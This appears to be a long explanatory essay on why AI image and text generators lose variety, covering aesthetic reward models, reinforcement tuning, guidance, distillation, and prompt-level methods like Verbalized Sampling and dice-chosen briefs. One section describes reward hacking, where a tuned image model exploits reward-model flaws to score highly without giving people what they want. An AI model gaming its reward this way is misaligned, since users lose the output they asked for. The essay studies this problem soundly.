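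Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive pictures applies the same selection more strongly, and later in training. In text models, supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples removed a lot of variety. It could easily do the same in image models, though there is much less evidence for them. Disley took a version of Stable Diffusion XL adapted to imitate Midjourney and repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own pictures, using 2,000 prompts from Midjourney users. Colours and textures became less varied with each round, but Disley judged this by eye, and repeated training on a model's own output is an unusually harsh test.

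### Tuning towards a high score

The evidence is much better on what happens when a score becomes the goal of training. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its score from the LAION predictor. Two existing methods, ReFL and DRaFT, use the predictor to calculate directly how the generator should change. Both achieved high aesthetic scores, but their pictures became much less varied and matched the prompts less well. Kang and colleagues' own method, which includes a KL penalty, had smaller losses in variety and prompt match.

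*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of loss preference mode collapse and defines it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward to score well without doing what people want. Here the model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, perhaps all in one style or all overexposed. The researchers blame biases in the reward model. The one they used, HPS-v2.1, tends to give smooth, glossy images higher scores than people would.

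To measure the collapse, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- For faces, the prompts specify age, ethnicity, gender and features such as arched eyebrows. The score is the average similarity between the faces' embeddings, so a lower score means more variety.
- For artistic style, prompts name one of 27 styles, such as Rococo or Pointillism. The score estimates how much of a collection of real art the generated pictures resemble, relative to a separate sample of real art.
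- Layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind. Software compares the positions of the objects in different pictures made from the same prompt.
- Tonal prompts ask for effects such as dim light or muted colour. The score adds together the spread in saturation, brightness and contrast.

Three of these tests measure whether a model can produce variety on explicit request. A model that draws glossy portraits by default could still score well if it produced a dim or Cubist picture when prompted. A low score is therefore more serious than a strong default style, because the model has failed to produce the requested variety.

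Chen and colleagues used several methods to tune FLUX.1 Dev, an openly available image model, with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO adapt the reinforcement learning method GRPO to images, SRPO is another existing method, and D²-Align is the team's own. The table also includes GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 reward | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | GenEval |
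|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before this tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

The two models with the highest rewards had the least variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of FLUX's style coverage and more than half of its tonal variety. The choice of reward made a large difference. When the researchers added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its GenEval score from 0.517 to 0.636. DanceGRPO's faces also became more varied, but its style coverage fell slightly further.

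### Correcting the reward

HPS-v2.1 converts the prompt and the picture into embeddings and gives a higher score the more closely they match. D²-Align began when Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt for a glossy picture lowered the picture's score, bringing it closer to human judgement.

Instead of searching for the best word, they learn a list of numbers, b, that shifts the prompt's embedding, e. They add b to e to get e₊ and subtract it to get e₋, and rescale both to length 1. The corrected embedding is

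ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

When ω = 1, ẽ equals e₊. The paper uses ω = 1.5, which places ẽ beyond e₊ by half the distance between e₋ and e₊. The corrected reward is the similarity between the picture and ẽ.

Training first adjusts b for 3,000 steps, with the generator held fixed, so that the generator's existing pictures score as highly as possible. It then holds b fixed and adjusts the generator for 20 steps to raise the corrected reward.

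Chen and colleagues describe b as a correction for the reward model's bias, but the first stage moves the target towards pictures the generator already makes, without any reference to gloss. The method may therefore work partly by keeping the model near its starting point, as a KL penalty does.

The comparison in the table also favours D²-Align because training lengths differed. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained the generator for 300 steps, while D²-Align and SRPO, which kept much more variety, trained it for only 20. The learned correction helps even without the shorter training. In a fairer test that added it to DanceGRPO and left the other settings unchanged, style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, above FLUX's original 0.179, and GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641.

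The correction also removed most of the gain in reward. DanceGRPO had raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.361, but with the correction it reached only 0.319. D²-Align kept more of the gain, scoring 0.343, but its GenEval score stayed below the original model's. Adding the reward for matching the prompt raised the GenEval score to 0.660, close to the original model's 0.663, but lowered the HPS-v2.1 score to 0.314.

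People liked D²-Align's pictures most, even though other models had higher HPS-v2.1 scores. Chen and colleagues asked 20 people to choose the best of five pictures for each of 100 prompts, one from each model in the table, and they chose D²-Align's 48.2% of the time. In a separate study of variety, D²-Align received 37.3% of the votes for style, compared with 18.2% for FLUX and 8.6% for Flow-GRPO. The same team designed the benchmark, the method and both studies, so an outside replication would be valuable.

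### Making the prompt count for more

Generation settings can narrow a model's output without any further training. Classifier-free guidance, the setting behind the guidance scale, makes the model estimate the noise in a picture twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without. Software then combines the two estimates:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

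With w = 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. With w = 7, the prompt's effect is seven times as large. The difference between the two estimates points roughly towards pictures in which the prompt is easiest to recognise. Strong guidance therefore favours an obvious teapot in the middle of the frame over one that is half hidden in a dark kitchen, although both fit the prompt.

*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from mode collapse by how much a user gains from extra attempts. Suppose one generator succeeds 90% of the time on half of its prompts and never on the rest, while another succeeds 30% of the time on all of them. With one picture per prompt, the first succeeds on 45% of prompts and the second on 30%. With eight pictures per prompt, the first succeeds at least once on about half the prompts, and the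 second on 94% (1 − 0.7⁸).

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large behaved similarly on a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asks for. A guidance scale of 7 gave the best result for a single picture, but a scale of 3.5 overtook it after a few attempts, and even a scale of 1 did eventually. With strong guidance, the model was more reliable on some prompts but failed all 256 attempts on others.

This test measures the content of a picture, not its style. However, *DIMCIM* found that raising the guidance scale made models better at adding a requested attribute but less varied when the prompt left that attribute open. *GRADE* (2024) found a similar trade-off across models, as those that followed prompts more closely showed less variety. That comparison can't separate the effect of guidance from other differences between the models.

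There is strong evidence that guidance reduces variety, although its contribution to the glossy look is less certain. Very strong guidance can oversaturate colours, which would add to the look directly, but ordinary settings may have little such effect.

### Fewer steps, fewer different pictures

A full diffusion model may need 50 steps to make a picture, which is slow and expensive. Companies therefore use distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher" model in a few steps. Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four tests. Every student did better than its teacher when each model made one picture per prompt. As the number of pictures per prompt rose to 256, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

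On three prompts, both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (the teacher) and its faster Turbo version (the student) always drew correct pictures. The average embedding distance between the teacher's pictures was still 2.5 to 3.4 times that between the student's, so the student lost variety on these prompts without any difference in correctness.

The effect depends on how the student learns. In distribution matching, developers train the student to match the teacher's overall distribution of pictures, often by minimising reverse KL. A student that generates in only a few steps may not be flexible enough to match that distribution, and minimising reverse KL then tends to make it miss some of the distribution's peaks.

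Consistency methods instead train the student to reach the same final picture from different points along the teacher's path from noise to image. Each starting noise therefore leads to a particular picture, so many different noises are less likely to produce the same one. The only student that stayed ahead of its teacher on all four tests used this approach. In a controlled comparison that used the same FLUX teacher for both methods, Wang and colleagues found that a distribution-matching method reduced variety as training went on, while a consistency-style method preserved it.

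Guidance and distillation can reinforce each other. *1.x-Distill* (2026) links some of the collapse in distribution matching to the guidance applied to the teacher during distillation, and reduces it by changing how that guidance works. *SenseFlow* (2025) tested the part of its distillation method that moves the student towards pictures people prefer, and found only a mild change in variety across 23 prompts. That test did not measure the effect of distillation as a whole.

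Much of the lost variety seems recoverable. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) used a student model that makes a picture in four steps. Most of the variety returned when the researchers replaced the student's first step with the teacher's and kept the other three. The later steps could evidently still produce many different pictures if the first gave them different starting points. The researchers then trained a small addition to the first step, which increased the number of trainable parameters in a FLUX model by about 0.002%.

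The loss of variety matters especially to people who generate several versions and pick one, as *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes. A faster model lets them generate more versions, but those versions are more alike.

Guidance and distillation make a model's pictures more alike. The glossy look that so many of them share probably comes more from the styles that aesthetic scorers and reward models rate highly.

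### What happens when users ask for an ugly picture

These scorers mark down blurred, bleak or clashing images, even when a user wants one. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether generators would make such images when asked. They presented a later version, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

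Researchers took 300 ordinary image descriptions and used a language model to rewrite each one to ask for effects people usually avoid, such as heavy blur, poor lighting or negative emotion. Ten generators each made one picture from the original description and one from the rewritten version. A second model, which reads both images and text, judged which picture better fitted the rewritten request. The generator failed if this model chose the picture made from the original description or found no difference. Even a slight move towards the requested effect counted as a success.

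The table shows how often each generator succeeded and the average score each set of pictures received from HPSv3, a newer reward model. The score serves here as a measure of conventional attractiveness. The researchers gave HPSv3 the original description for both sets.

| Generator | Score for ordinary requests | Score when asked for unattractive effects | Requests followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 56% |
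| DanceFlux, tuned with DanceGRPO | 13.9 | 12.8 | 36% |
| PrefFlux, tuned to follow prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 60% |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 78% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8.5 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Playground 2.5 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 71% |
| The same, tuned to follow prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 | 72% |
| The same, tuned for attractiveness | 13.5 | 10.7 | 69% |
| Google's Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 99% |

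DanceFlux failed on 64% of the requests and Flux Dev on 44%. DanceFlux also cleaned up existing pictures. When the researchers gave it an image that already had the requested flaws, along with the same request, its version scored 3.1 points higher on HPSv3 than the original. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste instead of a general one, raised the score by 2.2 points.

Aesthetic tuning didn't harm every model equally. The aesthetically tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 followed requests almost as often as the original, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. But its pictures were still more conventionally attractive, so it may have produced weaker versions of the requested effects. In a small check, the automatic judge's judgments matched people's 85% of the time, which is reliable enough for the large gaps in the table but not for differences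 of a few points.

Guo and colleagues then gave seven reward models both pictures and the rewritten request. HPSv3 scored the better-fitting picture higher only 38% of the time, compared with 57% for HPS-v2.1 and 85% for PickScore. Two older models, trained to match pictures with text but not on preferences, did so 91% and 97% of the time. The rewritten requests were therefore not too complicated for this kind of model, and the bias was much stronger in some reward models than in others.

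The results were similar for faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then used HPSv3 to score both versions against a prompt for the negative emotion. The angry face scored higher than the happy one in only 19% of cases, the frightened face in 32% and the sad face in 44%. They also tested HPSv3 on 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects of this kind, which scored 5.9 points lower than clean pictures that didn't fit the request.

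Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* is an early work of Fauvism, a movement known for its unnatural colours. HPSv3 gave it a score of 1.73, even though the prompt specified Fauvism. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1.

HPSv3 was not designed to judge museum paintings, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it understands art. But a generator that learns from it would lose reward for making similar images. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* similarly argues from art history that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have marked down Édouard Manet's *Olympia*, which later generations admired. The example shows why current taste is a poor guide to future taste, but it doesn't measure what generators have lost.

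Guo and colleagues also suggest that the narrowing could reinforce itself. Users who keep receiving glossy pictures may come to expect good output to look glossy. As polished pictures fill social media, people grow used to them, and the choices those people make become training data for the next model. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure either process. People may also tire of the look. Disley describes it as the dominant style of what critics call "AI slop", which suggests that some already have.

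### Is a polished default what users want?

A defender of current generators could reply that most people who type "a cat in a garden" want an attractive picture without having to specify the lighting, and that those who want something else can ask for it. On this view, a strong default style is a convenience, and generators should be judged on whether they follow explicit requests.

The claim that people like attractive pictures has reasonable support. Guo and colleagues accept that a population has common aesthetic preferences, and object mainly to letting them override what an individual asks for. According to Disley, Midjourney has also relied on its users' votes between pairs of pictures. But such votes compare single pictures, so they don't show that people want the same look for every subject. In Chen and colleagues' study, people also preferred D²-Align to the models that HPS-v2.1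 scored highest. An attractive default may therefore be popular without being as glossy as a reward model would make it.

Some models have a strong default look but still follow requests for something different. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures were about as conventionally attractive as Flux Dev's, with scores of 12.1 and 12.2. With prompts for unattractive effects, Nano Banana's score fell to 2.7, while Flux Dev's fell only to 9.1. The larger models in *DIMCIM* also had strong defaults and responded well to requests. So developers can let users get other looks without making the default less attractive.

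But a model can lose this ability. DanceFlux's pictures changed little when the request changed, and on DivGenBench, Flow-GRPO lost most of its range even though the prompts named the styles. Other models may follow a request only partly. Disley observes that Midjourney's pictures in other styles often keep some elements of its house style, though this is a user's impression, not a measurement.

A model's ability to follow explicit requests also helps only users who can describe what they want. A user who knows the word "Fauvism" can ask for it, but one who types "a portrait" ten times, hoping for variety, will get ten versions of the default look.

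## What can a product company do without training a model?

A product company controls the software between the user and the model, even if it only rents the model. If that software changed the request each time, a user who typed "a portrait" ten times could get ten quite different portraits.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The best-known method of this kind is Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues designed to get around the effects of typicality bias. The software asks for several answers and a probability for each. For coffee jokes, the prompt might read:

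> Write five different jokes about coffee. After each one, give the probability, from 0 to 1, that you would tell it. Choose at random from all the jokes you could tell.

The software separates the five jokes, draws one at random and shows the user only that one. It can follow the stated probabilities or give each joke an equal chance. Suppose the model returned the same five jokes every time, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. A weighted draw would give an effective number of 3.8 jokes, and an equal draw would give 5. The effective number can exceed 5 only if the lists differ from one call to the next.

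Another version of the prompt asks only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10. Zhang and colleagues found that lower limits produced more variety.

"Verbalized Sampling" argues that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke", that is one particular joke, but for a request for a distribution of jokes, it is a list of several. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten attempts, its probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text.

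The model writes these probabilities as text, and they aren't the token probabilities that software samples from. Models can often describe a spread of answers that they fail to produce when asked for one answer at a time, which is a good reason to let software draw from the spread the model describes.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 outputs per prompt, five at a time. The average embedding distance between these outputs was 1.6 to 2.1 times the distance between outputs from a direct request.

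The paper also reports a 25.7% improvement in human evaluation scores. Raters judged how different two outputs were on a scale from 1 to 4, so the scores measure variety, not quality.

| Task | Direct request | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The 25.7% figure matches the result for poems. The gain was about 12% for stories and 64% for jokes. For jokes, a plain list without probabilities produced nearly all of the gain.

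In another headline result, Verbalized Sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This figure comes from one task, continuing poems, and one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, whose developers released a version from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4% on the diversity measure. After preference tuning, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling.

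With Verbalized Sampling, models also gave more of the correct answers when Zhang and colleagues asked for members of a category, and made almost no extra mistakes. The researchers then had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems each and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 36.1% on mathematics tests when the problems came from Verbalized Sampling, compared with 34.3% for plain lists and 30.6% for direct requests.

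The main drawback is that the model writes five answers when the user may need only one, which takes roughly five times as many output tokens and makes the user wait longer. Quality also fell somewhat with the standard prompt, especially in smaller models, and fell further when the model had to write too many answers in a single call. Larger models avoided the drop when they reasoned first or were asked for further batches in the same conversation.

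### How the method fared in later tests

Two papers from 2026 tested Verbalized Sampling independently, and both found that asking for a plain list often works as well or better. The larger test, in *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared Verbalized Sampling with several other ways of prompting. The table shows Vendi scores for 256 outputs per prompt, counting only outputs that scored at least 95% of the average quality of direct answers to the same prompt. For images, the language model expanded a short request into a detailed prompt, and a separate model drew the picture.

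| Method | Opus 4.8: chat | Opus 4.8: stories | Opus 4.8: images | GPT-5.5: chat | GPT-5.5: stories | GPT-5.5: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Plain list | 7.9 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Random persona | 5.5 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| Random string of characters | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
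| Brief chosen by dice | 13.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 7.3 |

Verbalized Sampling beat direct requests in all six columns, so the basic effect holds for newer models. It lost to plain lists on chat and images but beat them on stories. Geng and colleagues tuned the length of the lists to 32 answers for chat and images and eight for stories, and they suspect this is why lists did better than in earlier work.

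Story quality also fell. With Claude Opus 4.8, 47% of the stories from Verbalized Sampling passed the quality check, compared with 80% of those from direct requests. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5, where 74% and 83% passed. Plain lists did much worse, with pass rates of 19% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for GPT-5.5.

The other test is in an appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They gave GPT-4o either the original Verbalized Sampling prompt or a plain request for a list as standing instructions. Coverage of good answers was 7.3% for 50 answers in both cases. Moving the plain request into the user's message raised coverage to 11.0%. Adding a request for probabilities to that message lowered it to 8.7%.

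Liu and colleagues also found that when models listed as many answers as they could, each answer was about a third as long as one requested alone, and later answers tended to be worse. A company that wants slogans can probably accept these drawbacks, but one that wants full stories should ask for only a few at a time.

### Is the lost variety beyond repair?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without further training. This seems to rule out every method in this section.

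Their evidence is narrower than their conclusion. The only change they made to how the tuned models answered was switching off visible reasoning, and they still gave the models the same request for one answer. They didn't test Verbalized Sampling, lists or varied briefs.

The two sets of results are compatible. Training may lock in a model's response to "write a story about a bear" without preventing it from writing other stories when prompted differently. The Tulu experiment fits this account, because responses to direct requests remained badly collapsed, with a score of 10.8%, while a new prompt nearly tripled that score. The experiment also partly supports Karouzos and colleagues, because a third of the base model's measured variety was still missing with the new prompt. But base models produce a lot of incoherent text, so nobody knows how much of that missing variety was useful.

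To settle the question, researchers could run Verbalized Sampling, plain lists and varied briefs on the 13 versions of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues studied, using the same 15 tasks and counting only acceptable outputs. If the tuned versions produced as much variety as the base model, training would not have removed it. If no prompt closed the gap, and the gap stayed widest in the versions that had lost the most variety, training would probably have removed something that prompts can't restore. The test should also include a larger model trained in a similar way, because the 13 versions have only 7 billion parameters each and small models may be too weak to follow the more complicated prompts.

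### Temperature and min-p

An older way to get more variety is to change how software picks each token. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier example of typicality bias, tuning cubed the shares of four writing styles. A temperature of 3 would exactly reverse that if it could act on whole answers rather than one token at a time.

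Temperature acts on every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. A 300-word story has about 400 tokens. If a high temperature gave each token a 0.5% chance of being badly wrong, 87% of stories would contain at least one error.

In tests, moderate increases in temperature made output slightly more varied, but larger increases made the text break down. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 990 ideas from GPT-4o at each temperature setting. The ideas fell into 22 categories at 1.0 and 23 at 1.5, and at 2.0 the text was often garbled. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and found that its stories were hardly more varied at 1.5 than at 1.0, while the share that passed the quality check fell from 75% to 52%.

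Min-p sampling tries to prevent the breakdown by excluding tokens that are much less likely than the top token. With min-p at 0.1, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability, so the cutoff is 9% when the top token has 90% and 0.5% when it has 5%. Software can therefore use a higher temperature where many continuations make sense, without picking nonsense where only one does.

The size of min-p's benefit is disputed. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites a critical analysis of the method titled *Min-p, max exaggeration*. Min-p also can't help if tuning has left only one likely token at the point where a story takes its direction. Zhang and colleagues found that temperature and min-p could add to the gains from Verbalized Sampling, so a company that has these settings can combine them with a better prompt. On their own, the settings are best suited to varying the wording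 of short texts.

### Which settings providers still offer

Several leading models no longer let customers change the temperature at all. Documentation from 2026, most recently from September, describes these restrictions:

- GPT-6 Astra accepts no temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers. OpenAI's own guide says that customers can't turn the reasoning off, so in effect the setting is gone.
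- GPT-6 Astra no longer returns token probabilities either, according to EvoLink, a company that resells access to models.
- Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a customer sends any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to LiteLLM.
- Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and a related setting called top-k, according to the reseller OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5.

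When a model ignores a setting, there is no warning, so a company whose code still sends a temperature of 1.3 to Opus 4.7 may wrongly believe that it is getting extra variety.

Companies also can't write the first words of Fable 5.1's replies, which used to be another way to vary outputs. Software could, for example, start one product description with a question and the next with a detail. Without token probabilities, a company can't directly see how strongly a model favors certain outputs, so it has to generate many and compare them.

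Companies that run an open model such as GPT-OSS or Qwen on their own servers keep control of the temperature and can read the token probabilities and fine-tune the model. With a closed model, access to the temperature and token probabilities doesn't determine whether a company can fine-tune, and the company has to check this for each model. So for many products, the prompt is now the main way to influence variety.

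### Changing the brief for every request

The last row of Geng and colleagues' table comes from a method that takes the random choices away from the model. To write a story about a dog, it works as follows:

1. The language model names four decisions that would shape the story, such as its setting and its narrator.
2. For the first decision, the model lists at least 32 options. Software picks one at random, with equal chances.
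3. The model lists options for the next decision that fit the choice already made, and software picks again. A story set in ancient Rome can then involve gladiators, which might never appear in a general list of dog stories.
4. After all four decisions, the model proposes eight overall approaches, and software picks one.
5. In a fresh conversation, the model writes the story from the finished brief.

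Four decisions with 32 options each give about a million combinations, and the final choice of approach raises that to more than eight million. Many of these would produce similar stories, but the total is far larger than any single list could hold.

The method depends on the dice, because when Geng and colleagues let Opus 4.8 choose from its own lists, it kept picking options near the middle and the Vendi score for chat fell from 10.6 to 5.3. Making the decisions independently of one another lowered the score from 10.6 to 8.0. With the dice, temperature also has little effect on the method. When GPT-OSS always picked the most likely token, chat scores fell by 5% for this method and by 37% for Verbalized Sampling.

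The method works best when a request leaves a lot open. The average quality of Opus 4.8's stories rose from 15.2 to 17.3 out of 20. But only 80% of its chat answers were valid, compared with 95% for direct requests, probably because some random choices clashed with what the user wanted. Each story also takes seven calls to the model. The researchers tested their own method and used a language model to judge quality, so an independent replication would be useful.

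A cheaper version adds a random persona to each request, such as a retired nurse or a bicycle mechanic, and asks the model to answer as that person would. In Geng and colleagues' tests, this beat Verbalized Sampling on all three tasks with Opus 4.8 and lost on all three with GPT-5.5, so a company needs to test it on the model it uses. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports that choosing personas that differ widely from one another can make responses more creative than drawing them at random.

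*The Profound Loneliness of Teaching a Computer to Have Taste*, by Swartz and Burns, describes how the design agency Upstatement tried personas on an old brand-naming job. The agency asked models to think like the fashion designers Virgil Abloh and Errolson Hugh and to explore widely before choosing. With this prompt, Claude considered about ten times as many words as it did with the plain prompt, and its names won the agency's vote. ChatGPT with no special prompt came second. This was one job with one group of voters, but it shows how a company that knows its field can choose better personas than a random list would provide.

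Many products include a sample of good writing in every prompt. If the sample is always the same, every output is likely to resemble it. The software can avoid this by choosing a different sample each time from a large collection.

### Sending requests to different models

A company could also rotate between models from different labs. This works only if the models' most common outputs differ, and often they don't. In a post about Verbalized Sampling, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT giving exactly the same coffee joke.

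Liu and colleagues measured the possible gain with 18 open models. They asked for 50 answers to each request, added up the quality scores of the distinct ones and divided by the highest total possible. On requests from real users, the best single model reached 23.8%. Picking a model at random for each request gave 18.1%, because many of the models were worse.

Using the best model for each request would have given 33.0%, so the models have different strengths, but it is hard to tell in advance which one to use. A small program trained to predict this from the request reached 26.3%. This approach leaves the language models unchanged, but a company would need its own examples to train the program.

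Splitting the 50 answers between two well-chosen models helped a little more, but adding a third or fourth model didn't help further. Mixing models may be more useful for a company that doesn't know which one is best. In a small test on ten requests, results rose from 20.9% with one randomly chosen model to 24.3% with the answers split among ten models.

### Varied images from the same request

Many image products already use a prompt expander, a language model that turns "a cat in a garden" into a detailed description. If the expander describes only a narrow range of garden pictures, it can make the results less varied. In Geng and colleagues' test, 256 direct expansions by Opus 4.8 produced pictures about as varied as three distinct images, even though the image model started from random noise as usual. Choosing the expansions by dice raised the equivalent number of distinct images to ten.

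However, the average score for following the original prompt fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the share of pictures that passed the quality check fell from 76% to 58%. An expander should therefore vary only what the user left open. If the user asks for a ginger cat at noon, the expander can randomly choose the planting and the camera angle, but not the cat's colour or the time of day.

If the image model allows it, a company can also lower the guidance scale. A tool that shows a single picture should keep the scale high, but one that generates eight for the user to choose from can accept more failures in exchange for more variety. A company can also rotate style references, which are pictures used to guide the look of the output. This helps users who can't describe a style in words.

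### An example: 1,000 product descriptions a day

Suppose a company sells a tool that writes product descriptions for online shops, 1,000 a day for several hundred customers. Each description reads well, but many of the shops sell similar mugs, and every mug description now seems to make the same claim, that the mug will make the buyer's morning better.

The company first needs to decide where it wants variety. Each shop probably wants a consistent voice, but no shop wants to sound like its rivals. So the tool uses the same brief for all of a shop's descriptions, setting a voice such as dry and technical or warm and chatty. It then varies the angle of each description, such as how a mug was made, who would use it or what problem it solves.

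The model can list these angles once for each type of product, and software can pick from the stored list at no cost. In Geng and colleagues' tests, independent choices like these produced somewhat less variety than choices that build on one another, but far more than direct requests.

For each new description, the tool then does the following:

1. It picks eight different angles and generates a candidate for each.
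2. It rejects any candidate that gets a fact about the product wrong, and any that falls below a minimum standard of writing.
3. It compares the remaining candidates with a record of every description it has produced for any customer.
4. It publishes the one that differs most from its nearest neighbour in the record, then adds it to the record before starting the next description.

The table shows how this could work for five of the eight candidates for one mug. The numbers are invented.

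| Opening | Facts correct | Quality | Similarity to the closest earlier text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better morning | Yes | 0.91 | 0.93 | Too close to an earlier text |
| The clay and the glaze | Yes | 0.86 | 0.78 | Published |
| A question to the reader | Yes | 0.84 | 0.81 | Acceptable, but less distinct |
| Dishwasher-safe, which is untrue | No | 0.88 | 0.70 | Rejected |
| A poem about tea | Yes | 0.62 | 0.55 | Below the minimum of 0.80 |

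If the tool chose on quality alone, it would publish another "better morning". Multiplying quality by distance would make it choose the poem, which scores 0.28 (0.62 × 0.45), over the clay and glaze, which scores 0.19 (0.86 × 0.22). The tool therefore needs to apply the minimum standard first and compare distances only among the candidates that pass.

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines creativity in a similar way, as high quality combined with average distance from a reference set. For a record of past work, the distance to the nearest text is more useful. A description with a similarity of 0.60 to 999 earlier texts and 0.98 to one more is almost a copy of that last text, but its average similarity is still about 0.60.

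If the judge gives typical text higher scores, a very high minimum quality score would remove the unusual candidates before the tool could select them. A moderate minimum that rejects writing with real faults leaves more candidates to choose from.

Selection is also limited to what the model writes. If only 2% of its mug descriptions start with the clay, eight ordinary candidates have a 15% chance of including one that does. Telling the model to start with the clay makes such a description almost certain.

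This would be affordable at OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each candidate takes 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, 8,000 candidates cost about $120 a day, or 12 cents per published description. Generating one candidate per description would cost about $15 a day. The model's reasoning tokens would add to both figures. A smaller model could write the candidates for less, though it might follow the briefs less well.

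The company needs a baseline to tell whether the tool is working, since two texts about mugs will score as fairly similar just because they share a subject. Many customers will have descriptions that people wrote before the shop adopted the tool, and these show how much descriptions of the same kind of product normally differ. The company can use that variation as a target, which it couldn't do for coffee jokes.

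The company also needs a separate check for a house style across products. Software can label the opening, structure and tone of every description, so the company can see whether half of them, from mugs to tents, open with a command. *Beyond One Output* (2026) points out that a single diversity score doesn't show how texts converge, so someone should also read a few dozen descriptions side by side each week.

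Comparing customers' texts raises a confidentiality question. The tool can use similarity scores without putting one shop's text into another shop's prompt, but the company should check that its contracts allow even this comparison.

After a year the record will hold 365,000 descriptions, and almost any new one will be close to one of them. A fixed similarity limit would then reject good descriptions and favour strange ones. The company can avoid this by comparing each description only with recent ones for the same type of product, and by rejecting outright only near-copies. Some repetition is acceptable because there are few true things to say about a product like a plain white mug, and repeating one is better than inventing something false.

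## What can a product company do by training its own model?

A better brief changes what a company asks of a model, but only training changes the model's defaults. In 2025 Krea, which sells tools for making images, tuned a model that another company had pretrained, aiming to replace the usual glossy look with a better one. In 2026 it released a model it had trained from scratch, this time aiming to offer many looks.

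### FLUX.1 Krea and the case for narrowing on purpose

FLUX.1 Krea, an image model that anyone can download, came out in late July 2025. Krea made it with Black Forest Labs, the lab behind the FLUX models. In a post quoted at length in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea argued that developers had focused on things they could test, such as whether a model can draw a wine glass filled to the brim, and had neglected the messier, more varied look of early generators. Krea also said that developers had relied on aesthetic scorers with strong biases of their own.

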